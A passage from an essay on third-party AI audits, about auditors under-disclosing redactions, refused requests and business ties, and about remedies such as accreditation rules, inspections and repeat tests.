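METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and Brinsa put "Mostly Redacted" in a headline. An evaluator that accepted the same cuts without mentioning them might have avoided that headline. Pellworth has the same problem, because its longer disclosure lists a former employee, a business tie, an incomplete register and a refused request, while the short one contains nothing to criticise. A developer choosing between two auditors might well prefer the one that writes the short version.

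Readers can compare how auditors answer the same questions. If one auditor discloses that it saw 60% of the records and another doesn't mention coverage, readers shouldn't assume the second saw them all. They can judge how much a weakness matters only if the auditor discloses it. As more auditors answer the same questions, refusing to answer becomes more suspicious, as with evaluators who don't report their number of runs.

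Individual readers can't change what developers want from an auditor, so common rules would do more. If an accrediting body required every auditor to report refused requests, redactions and business ties, a developer couldn't avoid those disclosures by hiring a firm that discloses less. California's rule on limitations does some of this for reports that go to the audited company. Inspections would discourage auditors from leaving out such facts, because an inspector could find a refused request in the correspondence. Repeat tests would help candid auditors, because readers would have another reason to trust the work if a second evaluator got the same result despite the weaknesses the first had admitted.

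An auditor might also describe a trivial conflict of interest at length and leave out a serious one, hoping that readers will take its frankness as a sign of honesty. Readers should therefore check which of the six questions the auditor has answered, and not trust an audit more because it sounds frank.
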